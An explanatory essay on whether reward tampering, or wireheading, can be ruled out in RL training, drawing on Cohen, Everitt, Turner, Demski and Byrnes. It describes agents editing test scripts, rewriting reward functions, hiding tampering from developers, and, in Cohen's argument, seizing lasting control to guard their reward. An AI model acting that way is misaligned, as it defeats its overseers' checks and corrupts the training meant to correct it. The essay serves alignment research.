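# Can wireheading be ruled out during training? Probabilistic and worst-case arguments about reward tampering

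## What wireheading is, and what it would mean to rule it out

Wireheading is getting a reward signal by interfering with whatever produces it, instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. The word goes back to experiments on rats. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds, then at McGill University, put an electrode into a rat's brain to study a region that controls sleep, but the electrode missed its target. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a shock, and rats were soon working to receive the current. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

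*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of his experiments with rats. Given a lever that sent current to its brain, a rat stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat tried the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Another test used a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms and a rat that had gone 24 hours without food. The rat received current halfway down the right arm, where it stopped and never reached the food. These results don't prove that the rats enjoyed the stimulation, because decades of later animal studies, discussed in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separate "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. But they do show that an animal that learns from a signal can learn to pursue the signal itself, at the expense of food. To form the lever-pressing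 habit, the rats needed the experimenters to supply a lever and a few minutes to try it.

Engineers train many AI systems with a signal that plays a similar role. Some of those systems can reach the mechanism that produces it, even if nobody deliberately gives them access. Can a developer show that a given training run will not produce an agent that pursues the signal itself?

### How reward changes an agent

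Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In each situation, a program called the agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the situation is the text so far, and each action is the next word or piece of a word.

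The methods that matter most here are policy-gradient methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives their common form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and J(θ) for the total reward that the agent can expect with them, so the left-hand side is the direction to move the parameters to get more reward. On the right, π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t in situation s_t, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes this action more likely. The advantage A_t is how much more reward the action brought than the average expected in that situation. The expectation is over attempts τ that the agent itself makes. After these attempts, training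 pushes the parameters towards each action the agent took if the advantage was positive and away from it if the advantage was negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

A simple way to estimate the advantage is to run the agent several times on one task and subtract the mean reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight earn 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the failures have one of −0.25. If all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the parameters don't change. As Lambert explains, many algorithms for language models apply one advantage value to the whole attempt, which makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including steps that had nothing to do with the success. Another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, stops pushing an action's probability further once it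 has moved a set fraction from its earlier value, which limits how far one batch of attempts can shift the policy.

Reward appears in the formula only as a number inside the advantage, so the formula does not distinguish reward for good work from reward obtained some other way. The sum includes only actions the agent took, so an action that never occurs in training has no term of its own, however much reward it would have brought. This is why it matters whether the agent explores, meaning that it tries actions it does not currently rate best. It can explore by random sampling or by deliberate choice. Whether random sampling alone turns up a rare action depends on the action's probability and the number of attempts.

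### A coding agent and its test script

Suppose an agent is being trained to write software. Each task is to write a function, such as one that sorts a list of dates. When the agent finishes, a test script runs the function on a few inputs and reports success or failure. The training program then gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The script is stored in a folder that the agent can write to.

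The agent can do the task by writing a function that sorts dates. Or it can read the test cases and write a function that returns the expected answers for exactly those lists and fails on any other. This is specification gaming, which gets high reward through an unintended solution while the script that checks the function works as built. Or the agent can edit the script to report success whatever the function does. The script is part of the reward channel, which is everything between the agent's behaviour and the number that updates the agent, including sensors, graders, scripts, human raters and stored values. Reward tampering is changing this channel so that it reports more reward than the behaviour earned.

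For this question, wireheading is best defined as a settled tendency to get reward by tampering instead of by doing the task, so a single edit is not enough to count. A reward optimiser is an agent that reliably chooses reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward. An agent can have either trait without the other. It might edit test scripts out of habit even where the real score comes from another machine and the edit gains nothing. That agent wireheads, or tries to, without tracking reward. Conversely, a reward optimiser that cannot reach any part of the reward channel may consistently write excellent code. A weaker trait, reward-seeking, is reasoning about what will bring reward and acting on it, whether the agent wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

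Authors use these words differently enough to mislead readers. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, count an agent as wireheading if it corrupts its reward signal, its reward function, its observations or even its stored beliefs. They conjecture that specification gaming is the only other way for an agent's goals to diverge from its designer's. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a forum post, limits the word to direct interference with the number that enters the learning algorithm. By that definition, our coding agent would be wireheading only if it overwrote the stored 1 or 0. Editing the script would be "reward function tampering", and feeding false data to an unmodified script would be tampering with its inputs. One commenter on the post would call all three wireheading, arguing that a single design change would fix them all, but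 another doubts that it would.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use "reward tampering" for any improper influence on the reward process and explicitly exclude gaming. "Tampering" has the same meaning here. "Reward hacking" is a less helpful term because its meaning varies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats it as another name for specification gaming, while Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. A news item about a model that "reward hacks" could therefore describe a hard-coded answer or a rewritten grader. Africa and Ting point out that gaming calls for a better specification of the reward, while tampering calls for an arrangement in which the agent does not control the signal.

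Africa and Ting's own experiment is hard to classify as either wireheading or gaming. They trained two small language models, rewarding each with the grade it gave its own work. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. When the same model was rewarded with an outside score instead, reward and quality both reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting call the self-graded result wireheading, and the grade is clearly inside the reward channel. But the model didn't alter anything, because the experimenters had built the channel to pass on whatever grade it received. By the definitions above, the inflated grades are therefore closer to gaming.

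### Four links between opportunity and wireheading

The same paper proves a lemma about when tampering yields more reward than honest work. Suppose reward ranges from 0 to 1, a tampering action is available in every situation and always yields 1, and honest work yields at most some lower average, r_task. Then the policy that maximizes reward tampers at every step and gets at least 1 − r_task more reward at each step than honest work would. For a coding agent that honestly solves 60% of its tasks, the difference is 0.4 per task.

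This identifies the policy that earns the most reward. It doesn't establish whether training will reach that policy, because training uses the formula above to update the agent one batch of attempts at a time. Four events must happen for a training run to turn an agent with no tendency to wirehead into one that does.

Tampering must first be sampled, which means that at some point in training the agent edits the script or interferes with the channel in another way. It must then be reinforced, which means that the edit brings more reward than the average for that task and the update makes it more likely. An edit that a monitor catches and scores 0 is not reinforced. Neither is an edit on a task where every attempt gets a reward of 1 anyway, because the advantage is zero.

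Next, the tendency must spread to other situations. The parameters that an update changes also govern the agent's behaviour elsewhere, so a habit learned in one folder may or may not appear in another. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between models that learn to exploit a faulty reward in training and models that exploit a faulty task description in use. The paper notes that the training often causes the later behaviour, but measures the later behaviour directly.

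Last, tampering must become a goal the agent pursues. Such an agent looks for the script in an unfamiliar folder, tries another route when the file is read-only, and abandons its task. Some argue that trained agents will seldom reach this stage, because reward strengthens whatever the agent was already doing and doesn't necessarily make it want reward.

Write S for sampling, R for reinforcement, G for the spread to other situations and W for the pursuit that completes the chain. Then

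$$P(\text{all four}) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S)\,P(G \mid S,R)\,P(W \mid S,R,G)$$

No factor exceeds 1, so a low upper bound on any one of them also bounds the product. But each later factor is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A language model starts reinforcement learning after reading a great deal about reward and about machines that pursue it. If such a model edits the script at all, it may do so because it is already inclined to pursue reward, which would make the later steps more likely than they would be after a random edit.

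### Impossible, improbable, or not seen

People who claim to have ruled out wireheading may mean that a link cannot occur, that its probability is below some bound, or that nobody has observed it. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

In a worst-case argument, the conclusion is that the bad outcome cannot happen under any behaviour or circumstance that the assumptions allow. Suppose the developer moves the test script to a machine that the agent cannot write to. Then no policy, however capable or ill-disposed, can edit the script, so sampling cannot produce that kind of tampering. The conclusion holds only for what the assumptions cover. If a human rater also reads the agent's reports, the rater is part of the reward channel too, and file permissions do not stop the agent from deceiving the rater. Everitt and colleagues make a worst-case claim about incentives. They argue that for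 agents built on their design principles, tampering is not a means to reward at any level of capability. They confine the claim to the objective that training sets, and leave aside the separate problem of whether the trained network adopts that objective.

A developer making a probabilistic argument accepts that the outcome may be possible but claims that its probability is below a stated level, for example one in ten thousand for a particular training run. The developer then has to estimate the probability of at least one link and give reasons to trust the estimate. Sampling looks like the easiest link to estimate because the policy assigns a probability to every action, but tampering covers an open-ended set of action sequences, and their probabilities change with each update. A developer can present a worst-case or a probabilistic argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument,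 backed by evidence, that a system or training run is safe enough in a stated setting.

An empirical argument rests only on people having looked for tampering and found little or none. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models, after training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of held-out trials. Either side can fairly cite that figure. The rate was low even though the experimenters had designed the training to encourage such behaviour, under conditions that, according to the review, may not arise naturally. But some tampering did occur, and neither retraining the models against gaming nor training them for harmlessness eliminated it.

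A clean record also depends on where people looked. If an agent leaves a writable test script alone in a thousand runs, that is good evidence about how it treats test scripts. To use those runs as evidence about how it would treat stored reward values or human raters, a developer has to assume that it would behave the same way in those cases, and the runs don't test that assumption.

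## The case that strong enough training selects for reward tampering

A clean record limits what the agent can know, as well as its developer. Whenever the coding agent has earned a reward honestly, its function worked, the test script reported success and the training program stored a 1. The agent has never seen one of these events without the others, so it can't tell from experience which of them reward depends on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue from this ambiguity that an advanced enough agent would interfere with its reward channel.

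### The box and the camera

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly states how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumes away the problem of choosing a good reward. But the number still has to reach the agent, so a camera points at the box, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions make the number rise, because nobody can give it a complete model of the real world the way a programmer can give it the rules of chess.

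At least two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Reward may equal the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera sees, the proximal model. The agent can distinguish them only by tampering, for example by sliding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The reward then follows the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. No test of this kind could refute the proximal model, because every reward the agent receives comes through the camera.

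An agent that has learned this does best by controlling what the camera sees and making sure nobody ever interferes. Cohen expects it to keep putting energy and materials into its defences even when its reward is almost certain, because even a small gain in certainty raises its expected reward.

Cohen and colleagues make the conclusion conditional on "a few assumptions", and in the interview Cohen lists six:

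1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information that is worth having.
3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little compared with the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward, by taking over the world if necessary.
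6. It can beat weaker opponents, here the people who want to stop it, in any game that it is possible to win.

The third assumption carries the conclusion. Let D be any record of experience without tampering. Both hypotheses predict D equally well, so by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid D)}{P(\text{box}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{box})}$$

A million honest runs don't change the odds, so whether the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously depends on the odds it starts with. Cohen says that these vary with the agent and its surroundings. An agent that only plays chess can explain its reward by the simple hypothesis that winning brings reward. The rival hypothesis involves a planet, a computer on it and a program that evaluates the game. This is so much more complicated that the agent would never test it, and it is hard to see how it could do so through chess moves.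 But an agent that must understand computers and cameras to do its work already knows most of what the rival hypothesis involves. The coding agent is in that position, because it must know what files and scripts are to do its job.

Whether a trial edit is worth making depends on the agent's starting odds, the reward it risks and the number of tasks left. Suppose the coding agent honestly solves 60% of its tasks and gives a 1% chance that an edited script would still bring reward. By trying an edit, it loses at most the 0.6 it would expect from an honest attempt. If the edit works, the agent gains 0.4 on every later task. With 1,000 tasks left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 4, so the trial is worth making. It would not be worth making with only five tasks left, when the expected gain is 0.02, or with a starting probability of one in a billion, even with 1,000 tasks left.

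One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent that the paper doesn't count, by showing it such cases during training and marking them as false rewards. Cohen replies that the mark must also reach the agent through some physical channel, such as a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button", which is more complicated but still fits all the data. He allows that enough complications of this kind might make an agent dismiss the hypothesis, and would like people to find out whether that is possible.

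Cohen's agent sees its reward and plans to get more, but a language model trained by policy gradients usually doesn't see its reward, which goes to the training program. Cohen answers that a generally capable agent has to discover new goals as it works. An agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what counts as success. It can tamper with that observation whether or not anyone calls it reward. For the coding agent, the observation could be the script's printed output. Cohen also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to get reward.

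That doubt is partly a forecast about future algorithms. Current agents sometimes settle on the wrong goal with complete confidence. For example, an agent trained in a game where the star is always on the right may keep running right after someone moves the star. Cohen expects such closed-mindedness to hurt performance, and therefore expects better training to remove it. The interviewers object that evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow, acts only on lives that people actually live, and has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could try out policies in imagined situations before they arise. This reasonably explains why training may differ from evolution, but not at what level of capability the difference would appear.

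Cohen does not think the argument extends to weaker agents. If an agent tampered before it could stop people from switching it off, they would do so and it would lose all its later reward, so a far-sighted agent would hold back. If so, such an agent's honest record is poor evidence of what it would do once it could stop them. The coding agent has less reason to wait, because if nobody inspects the script, editing it earns a reward of 1 at the end of the task.

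### A guarantee that no agent can have

The box example leaves it open how badly an agent might do if it can't trust its reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the problem a formal statement and prove a worst-case result. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions, a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A true reward function Ṙ assigns to each state the reward it deserves. To this they add a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in a state into the reward the agent observes there:

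$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

The result is a corrupt reward Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only the observed reward, while the designer cares about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues use "corrupt" to cover more than tampering. They apply it to a boat-racing agent that went in circles hitting the same targets and lost every race, which is specification gaming in the sense used here. They also apply it to a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower.

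They measure performance by regret, the true reward that an agent loses compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. Write μ for a world, π for a policy, s₀ for the starting state, and Ġ_t for the total true reward expected up to time t. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,s_0,t)=\max_{\pi'}\left[\dot G_t(\mu,\pi',s_0)-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi,s_0)\right]$$

For a class of worlds M, the worst-case regret Reg(M, π, s₀, t) is the largest regret that the policy has in any world in the class. The no-free-lunch theorem then runs as follows. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and let M allow every true reward function and every corruption function on the given states. Then for every policy, starting state and time,

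$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\,\mathrm{Reg}(M,\check\pi,s_0,t)$$

So even the best policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy imaginable.

An example with a robot and two rooms shows where the half comes from. The robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one possible world both readings are right, and in another both are wrong, so the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. The robot sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction f of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − f per step in the first world and f per step in the second. At least one of these losses is a half or more, and the most any robot could lose is 1 per step.

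The theorem covers all policies, however capable, but it evaluates each policy by its worst case in an unrestricted class of worlds. It contains no probabilities, so it doesn't imply that most worlds are like the worst one, or that training tends to produce agents that tamper. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. But the theorem does show that any guarantee must include an assumption about the reward channel.

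Their second negative result is more troubling because it holds even under generous assumptions. They let designers certify some states as safe and cap the number of corrupt states among the rest. They also let the agent travel between any two states, stay wherever it likes, and find plenty of states with high true reward. They then compare two idealised Bayesian agents. One maximises observed reward. The other maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it. For any cap above one corrupt state, there is a class of worlds in which both agents can have an average regret of 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With 100 states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. (The proof assumes that, in some world of the class, one state looks strictly best to the agent after it has visited them all.) The second agent fails because it has no way to learn which states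 are corrupt. It settles on whichever observed reward seems the best evidence of high true reward, and a corrupt state can show that observed reward. Everitt and colleagues then study richer feedback and less aggressive optimisation as remedies, but these depend on further assumptions.

### What feedback can and cannot penalise

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, applied the same ambiguity to training itself in an online exchange with Alex Turner, who argues that trained agents will seldom come to pursue reward for itself. Demski gave up Daniel Dewey's older claim that reinforcement learners maximise observed reward by definition, agreeing with Turner that it was a false explanation of the danger. His own argument compares two equally competent policies. One would tamper and relies on an accurate picture of the process that produces reward, including the sensors, the scripts and the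 people, while the honest one relies on the picture its designers would prefer, in which only the task matters. The accurate picture always predicts reward at least as well as the preferred one, so feedback can never penalise the honest policy less than the one that would tamper.

Demski's claim is about a tendency to tamper whenever it will work, and penalties for particular acts don't remove that tendency. A developer who catches an edit to the test script can score it 0, but an accurate picture of the reward process includes the developer. An agent that relies on that picture will avoid the edits that people catch and make the others. Demski gave the example of training an agent not to manipulate its circuitry, which still leaves it free to manipulate people.

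But "at least as well" allows a tie. If tampering never increases reward during training, the honest agent and the potential tamperer earn the same reward, and feedback gives no reason to expect one over the other. A tie is enough to support Demski's point that reward alone can't rule tampering out, but it doesn't show that training selects for tampering.

Turner's reply uses the tie. He thought developers should deal with wireheading less through what they reward than through when they reward it. Suppose an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its training, and making diamonds already earns full reward. When it later learns how reward works, a motive to pursue reward would not increase the reward it gets. The advantages are close to zero, so the updates that would build the new motive almost vanish. Turner offered this to illustrate that a training process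 can make a bad outcome less likely even if no reward signal forbids it, though he did not call it a decisive rebuttal. He also rejected Demski's picture of candidates competing to predict reward. In his view, training strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded actions, regardless of how accurate the agent's beliefs about reward are.

Demski disagreed, with low confidence. In some theoretical work on large neural networks, training moves the parameters so little that the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is close to a linear function of them. Each piece of data then pushes the parameters in nearly the same direction whenever it arrives. All the hypotheses are in effect present from the start, and their order hardly matters. Demski allowed that this may fit language models better than reinforcement learning. He also accepted that developers might avoid some failures by fixing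 certain values early, before the system can model its own training, but he found it hard to imagine powerful tools for doing so. Turner answered that the linear picture would also rule out cases where order does matter. If an agent that values diamonds finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero, no later data can make it care about reward.

Turner's counterexample shows that the order of events in training can matter, but only for an agent that already controls its training. Neither side had measurements. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, gives Turner some support. In its toy model, the solution that training reaches can depend on which strategies the agent tries first. But Turner's diamond story also requires the agent to know nothing about reward while its values form. A developer would struggle to arrange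 that for a language model, which has already read about reward.

### Why varied training might favour thinking about reward

If several kinds of agent would earn the same reward, something besides reward must determine which kind a training run produces. AI safety researchers Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in December 2025 to reason about this. The model treats an agent's motives and habits as cognitive patterns that compete for influence. Under this model, the patterns most likely to remain after training are those whose actions during training did most to get them selected.

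*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, describes three kinds of pattern that can do well in training. Fitness-seekers want reward, or the continued influence that reward brings. Schemers get reward so that they survive training and can pursue a different long-term goal afterwards. Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happened to be rewarded, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user. The best-performing versions of all three behave alike in training and tamper when doing so increases reward. Later, however, a capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as these became available, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything it had practised.

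*Physics of RL* (2026) turns part of this into equations. It sorts every attempt at a task into those where the model reasons about reward and those where it doesn't. Let p be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, s_R the average reward of such attempts and s_L the average reward of the others. The expected reward is

$$J=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

The post calls s_R the reward-seeking skill and s_L the local skill, because s_L comes from habits that fit one environment. The difference s_R − s_L is the skill gap. Learnability is how fast a skill, or the tendency to think about reward, responds to training.

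Reward-seeking is at a disadvantage because it starts out rare. If a single adjustable number sets p through a logistic curve, the slope of J with respect to that number is p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L). With p = 0.01, s_R = 0.6 and s_L = 0.4, this slope is about 0.002. The corresponding slope for the local skill, (1 − p)s_L(1 − s_L), is about 0.24, 120 times as large, because 99% of attempts exercise that skill. With equal learnabilities, the local habits catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins only if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if its own skill improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

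Transfer changes this, because an update in one environment also affects behaviour in others, and in the model these effects add up. Suppose that half of each update towards thinking about reward carries over to every other environment, while local skills, such as a trick for sorting dates, don't carry over at all. With 1,000 environments, the slope for reward-seeking rises about 500-fold, to 0.99, because every environment gives practice in asking what the grader wants. The slope for the local skill is still 0.24.

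This is why the model links more varied training to more reward-seeking. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 different environments, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern persists as long as reward-seeking brings better results on average and transfers no worse than local skills. But the post tunes the scale of each simulation, so the number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over means little in itself.

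The post calls several of its simplifying assumptions strong and unrealistic: that each attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, that one number captures the tendency, that transfers add up linearly, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help reward-seeking attempts at it. Dropping the last assumption would probably strengthen the conclusion, since an agent that reasons about reward can also use ordinary skills. But one commenter on the post thinks the model should include a penalty for the extra reasoning. If reward-seeking only works on top of the local skill, it may not be worth learning. Another objection is that the same mathematics would favour any broadly useful way of thinking. That includes arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, and a habit of reading instructions carefully and following them.

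The model's hypotheses have not been tested so far. *Physics of RL* proposes building small language models in which experimenters can measure the skill gap and the transfer directly, and describes checking the assumptions one by one in existing training runs as hopeless. The model also describes only how reward-seeking emerges, and does not yet cover how tampering does.

### When reward and the task come apart

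The standard objection to all these arguments is that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies it. If every rewarded attempt also completed the task, training favoured agents that care about the task exactly as much as it favoured agents that care about reward. *Physics of RL* accepts a version of this objection, acknowledging that even an endless training run could produce an agent with no concept of reward. In the extreme case, the agent has just memorised a good action for every situation.

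The objection holds as long as the agent has to do the task to get the reward, but a successful edit to the test script gets the reward without doing the task. Suppose that in eight attempts at one task the agent edits the script once and gets 1, while four of the seven honest attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.625. The edit has an advantage of 0.375, the same as each honest success, and the three failures have −0.625 each. The average advantage of the honest attempts is therefore about −0.05. If the task is too hard for the agent and all seven honest attempts fail, the edit has an advantage of 0.875. Training then selects for tampering over honest work, most strongly on the tasks where the developer most wants to see progress.

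Rewarding tampering doesn't select between the possible reasons for it. An agent with a narrow habit of editing a particular grading script gets the same update as an agent that wants reward and edits the script to get it. Tampering doesn't require foresight either. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that a policy could tamper a little at random, then more because tampering was rewarded, until it did so reliably. Varied training can separate the narrow habit from the general motive, because the habit produces no reward where the script has another name or the grader is a person. But this favors the general motive only if tampering succeeds in many of those environments too. Where it seldom does, an agent that simply does the task gets as much reward as the reward-seeker, and the model's inclinations before the run may decide which of them emerges.

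## The case that trained agents will seldom come to pursue reward itself

Training updates an existing network based on what that network did, so a model's inclinations can decide the outcome. Alex Turner builds a general argument on this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks, will not produce agents that value the reward signal for its own sake and above everything else. Many textbooks say that trained agents try to maximise reward, and Turner still believed this while doing his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world to plan.

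In the discussion below the essay, Turner estimated about a 60% chance that agents care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, and roughly a 2–5% chance that they end up deciding mainly by reward or something tightly correlated with it. Both numbers are his own judgements and don't follow from the argument.

### What an update strengthens

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thoughts that the shop is nearby, the friends are good company, and the slice is close enough to bite. If the person wasn't thinking about reward, no thought about reward gets strengthened. Someone who was thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" would have that thought strengthened too, and might in time come to care mostly about reward. Turner accepts this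 as one path to wireheading but sees no reason to expect it by default.

Turner then replaces the word "reward", which suggests pleasure, with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button that updates a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen routines for spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would only train itself to press the button more, and nothing in its history has given it a reason to want that. Turner also answers the objection that the robot would think about reward from the start and have that thought reinforced. He replies that if the walls were blue every time the robot earned reward, nobody would expect it to end up pursuing blue walls.

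But the comparison works only if thinking about reward is as useless for choosing actions as thinking about the walls. Critics in the essay's comments replied that thinking about reward is often useful, because reward almost never matches the task exactly. When people rate an agent's answers, it can nearly always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Similarly, the coding agent may gain a lot by guessing which inputs the test script will try. One critic thought this a strong reason to expect training to favour agents that choose whichever actions they expect to be rewarded.

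Turner objected that this explains why such an agent would do well but not how training would produce it. He described an agent in a maze. An update that makes "go right" more likely where the exit is on the right, but not where there is a wall, has to give the agent some way of telling exits from walls, but it doesn't have to teach the agent anything about where in memory the reward is stored. That is persuasive for mazes, but in the coding example, which action is rewarded depends partly on what the script checks.

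Turner's original essay also said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as a general description of policy gradients, because the update changes every parameter that could have made a rewarded action more likely, including some that played no part in choosing it. Training can therefore create new computations, which is how a network that starts out as random numbers learns anything. The corrected essay says only that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. So an agent that doesn't think about reward now is less likely to start, but it still could.

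In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes had earlier examined which thoughts get credit for a reward. He considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world, as he thinks people do. A simple mechanism updates the planner's desires whenever reward differs from what the agent predicted. Once a child has learned to predict the reward from sweets, the prediction error is zero and the mechanism leaves the child's desires unchanged. When the child later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward, no error remains to make those signals desirable. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". He adds that credit may go mainly to whatever slightly precedes the surprise, which would exclude the reward signal itself. He thinks a weak drive to wirehead that competes with other desires is more likely than a strong one that displaces them all.

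"Finders keepers" protects the older desire only while that desire predicts reward accurately. If a bug makes the test script fail some working functions and pass some broken ones, "my function works" predicts reward less accurately than "the script reports success", and prediction errors return.

Turner acknowledged that varied training might favour thinking about reward, an idea *Physics of RL* later put into equations. But he added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

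### What the convergence theorems assume

Some theorems do guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table estimating how much future reward each situation leads to and improves it in rounds:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

V_k(s) is the estimate for situation s after k rounds, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later reward count for less. Each round passes value back from a situation to those that can lead to it.

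Suppose the coding agent earns an average of 0.6 per task by working honestly. It could instead give up one task's reward to edit the test script, then get 1 on every later task. With γ = 0.9, working honestly forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, while editing first is worth 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9. After enough rounds, editing has the higher value in the table, so the resulting policy edits the script. In Turner's example, there is a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, and value iteration would spread its value back to earlier states until you set off to get it.

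Value iteration can do this because it starts with full knowledge of where each action leads. Algorithms that learn from experience generally get such guarantees only if they keep trying every action in every situation. Real agents can't do that, because an agent that tried everything even once would soon destroy itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents, "even in spirit".

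In the comments he imagined a glitch in the video game StarCraft that gave an agent a million points of reward for 300 precise actions in a row. Even if the agent had a 90% chance of taking each correct action, it would complete the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts (0.9³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴), so in practice training would never reinforce the trick.

This refutes the idea that reinforcement learning must produce wireheading, but it doesn't show that a given run won't. A language model has read many scripts, and may need only two or three commands to edit a test script. One critic also doubted that gaps in exploration would lead an agent to value the task over reward. The critic argued that if the two differ a little in the situations the agent does meet, training favours reward there without any unusual exploration. Byrnes answered that the first few examples might still leave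 an agent wanting mostly to complete the task, and that an agent with enough foresight could then avoid situations where the two differ.

### An agent that declines to tamper

Turner makes a similar argument from the stability of goals. An intelligent agent that cares about putting rubbish away can foresee that pressing the reward button would make it care about the button, and that less rubbish would then get put away. Pressing the button is therefore a bad plan by its present values. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead. Someone who cares about dogs, for example, doesn't want to become a person who cares only about a drug.

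In the discussion he illustrated the argument with an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which bring a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. The agent predicts that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, so it stays out of the maze. Because it never eats the blueberry, no update trains it to seek blueberries, however long training continues.

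Byrnes pointed out that a well-designed agent would need this kind of foresight anyway. To learn that dropping an anvil on its head is a bad idea, it must predict the result instead of trying it. The same ability lets it decide against an addictive drug it has never taken. Incomplete exploration might therefore keep such an agent from ever wireheading. But Byrnes would have claimed only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

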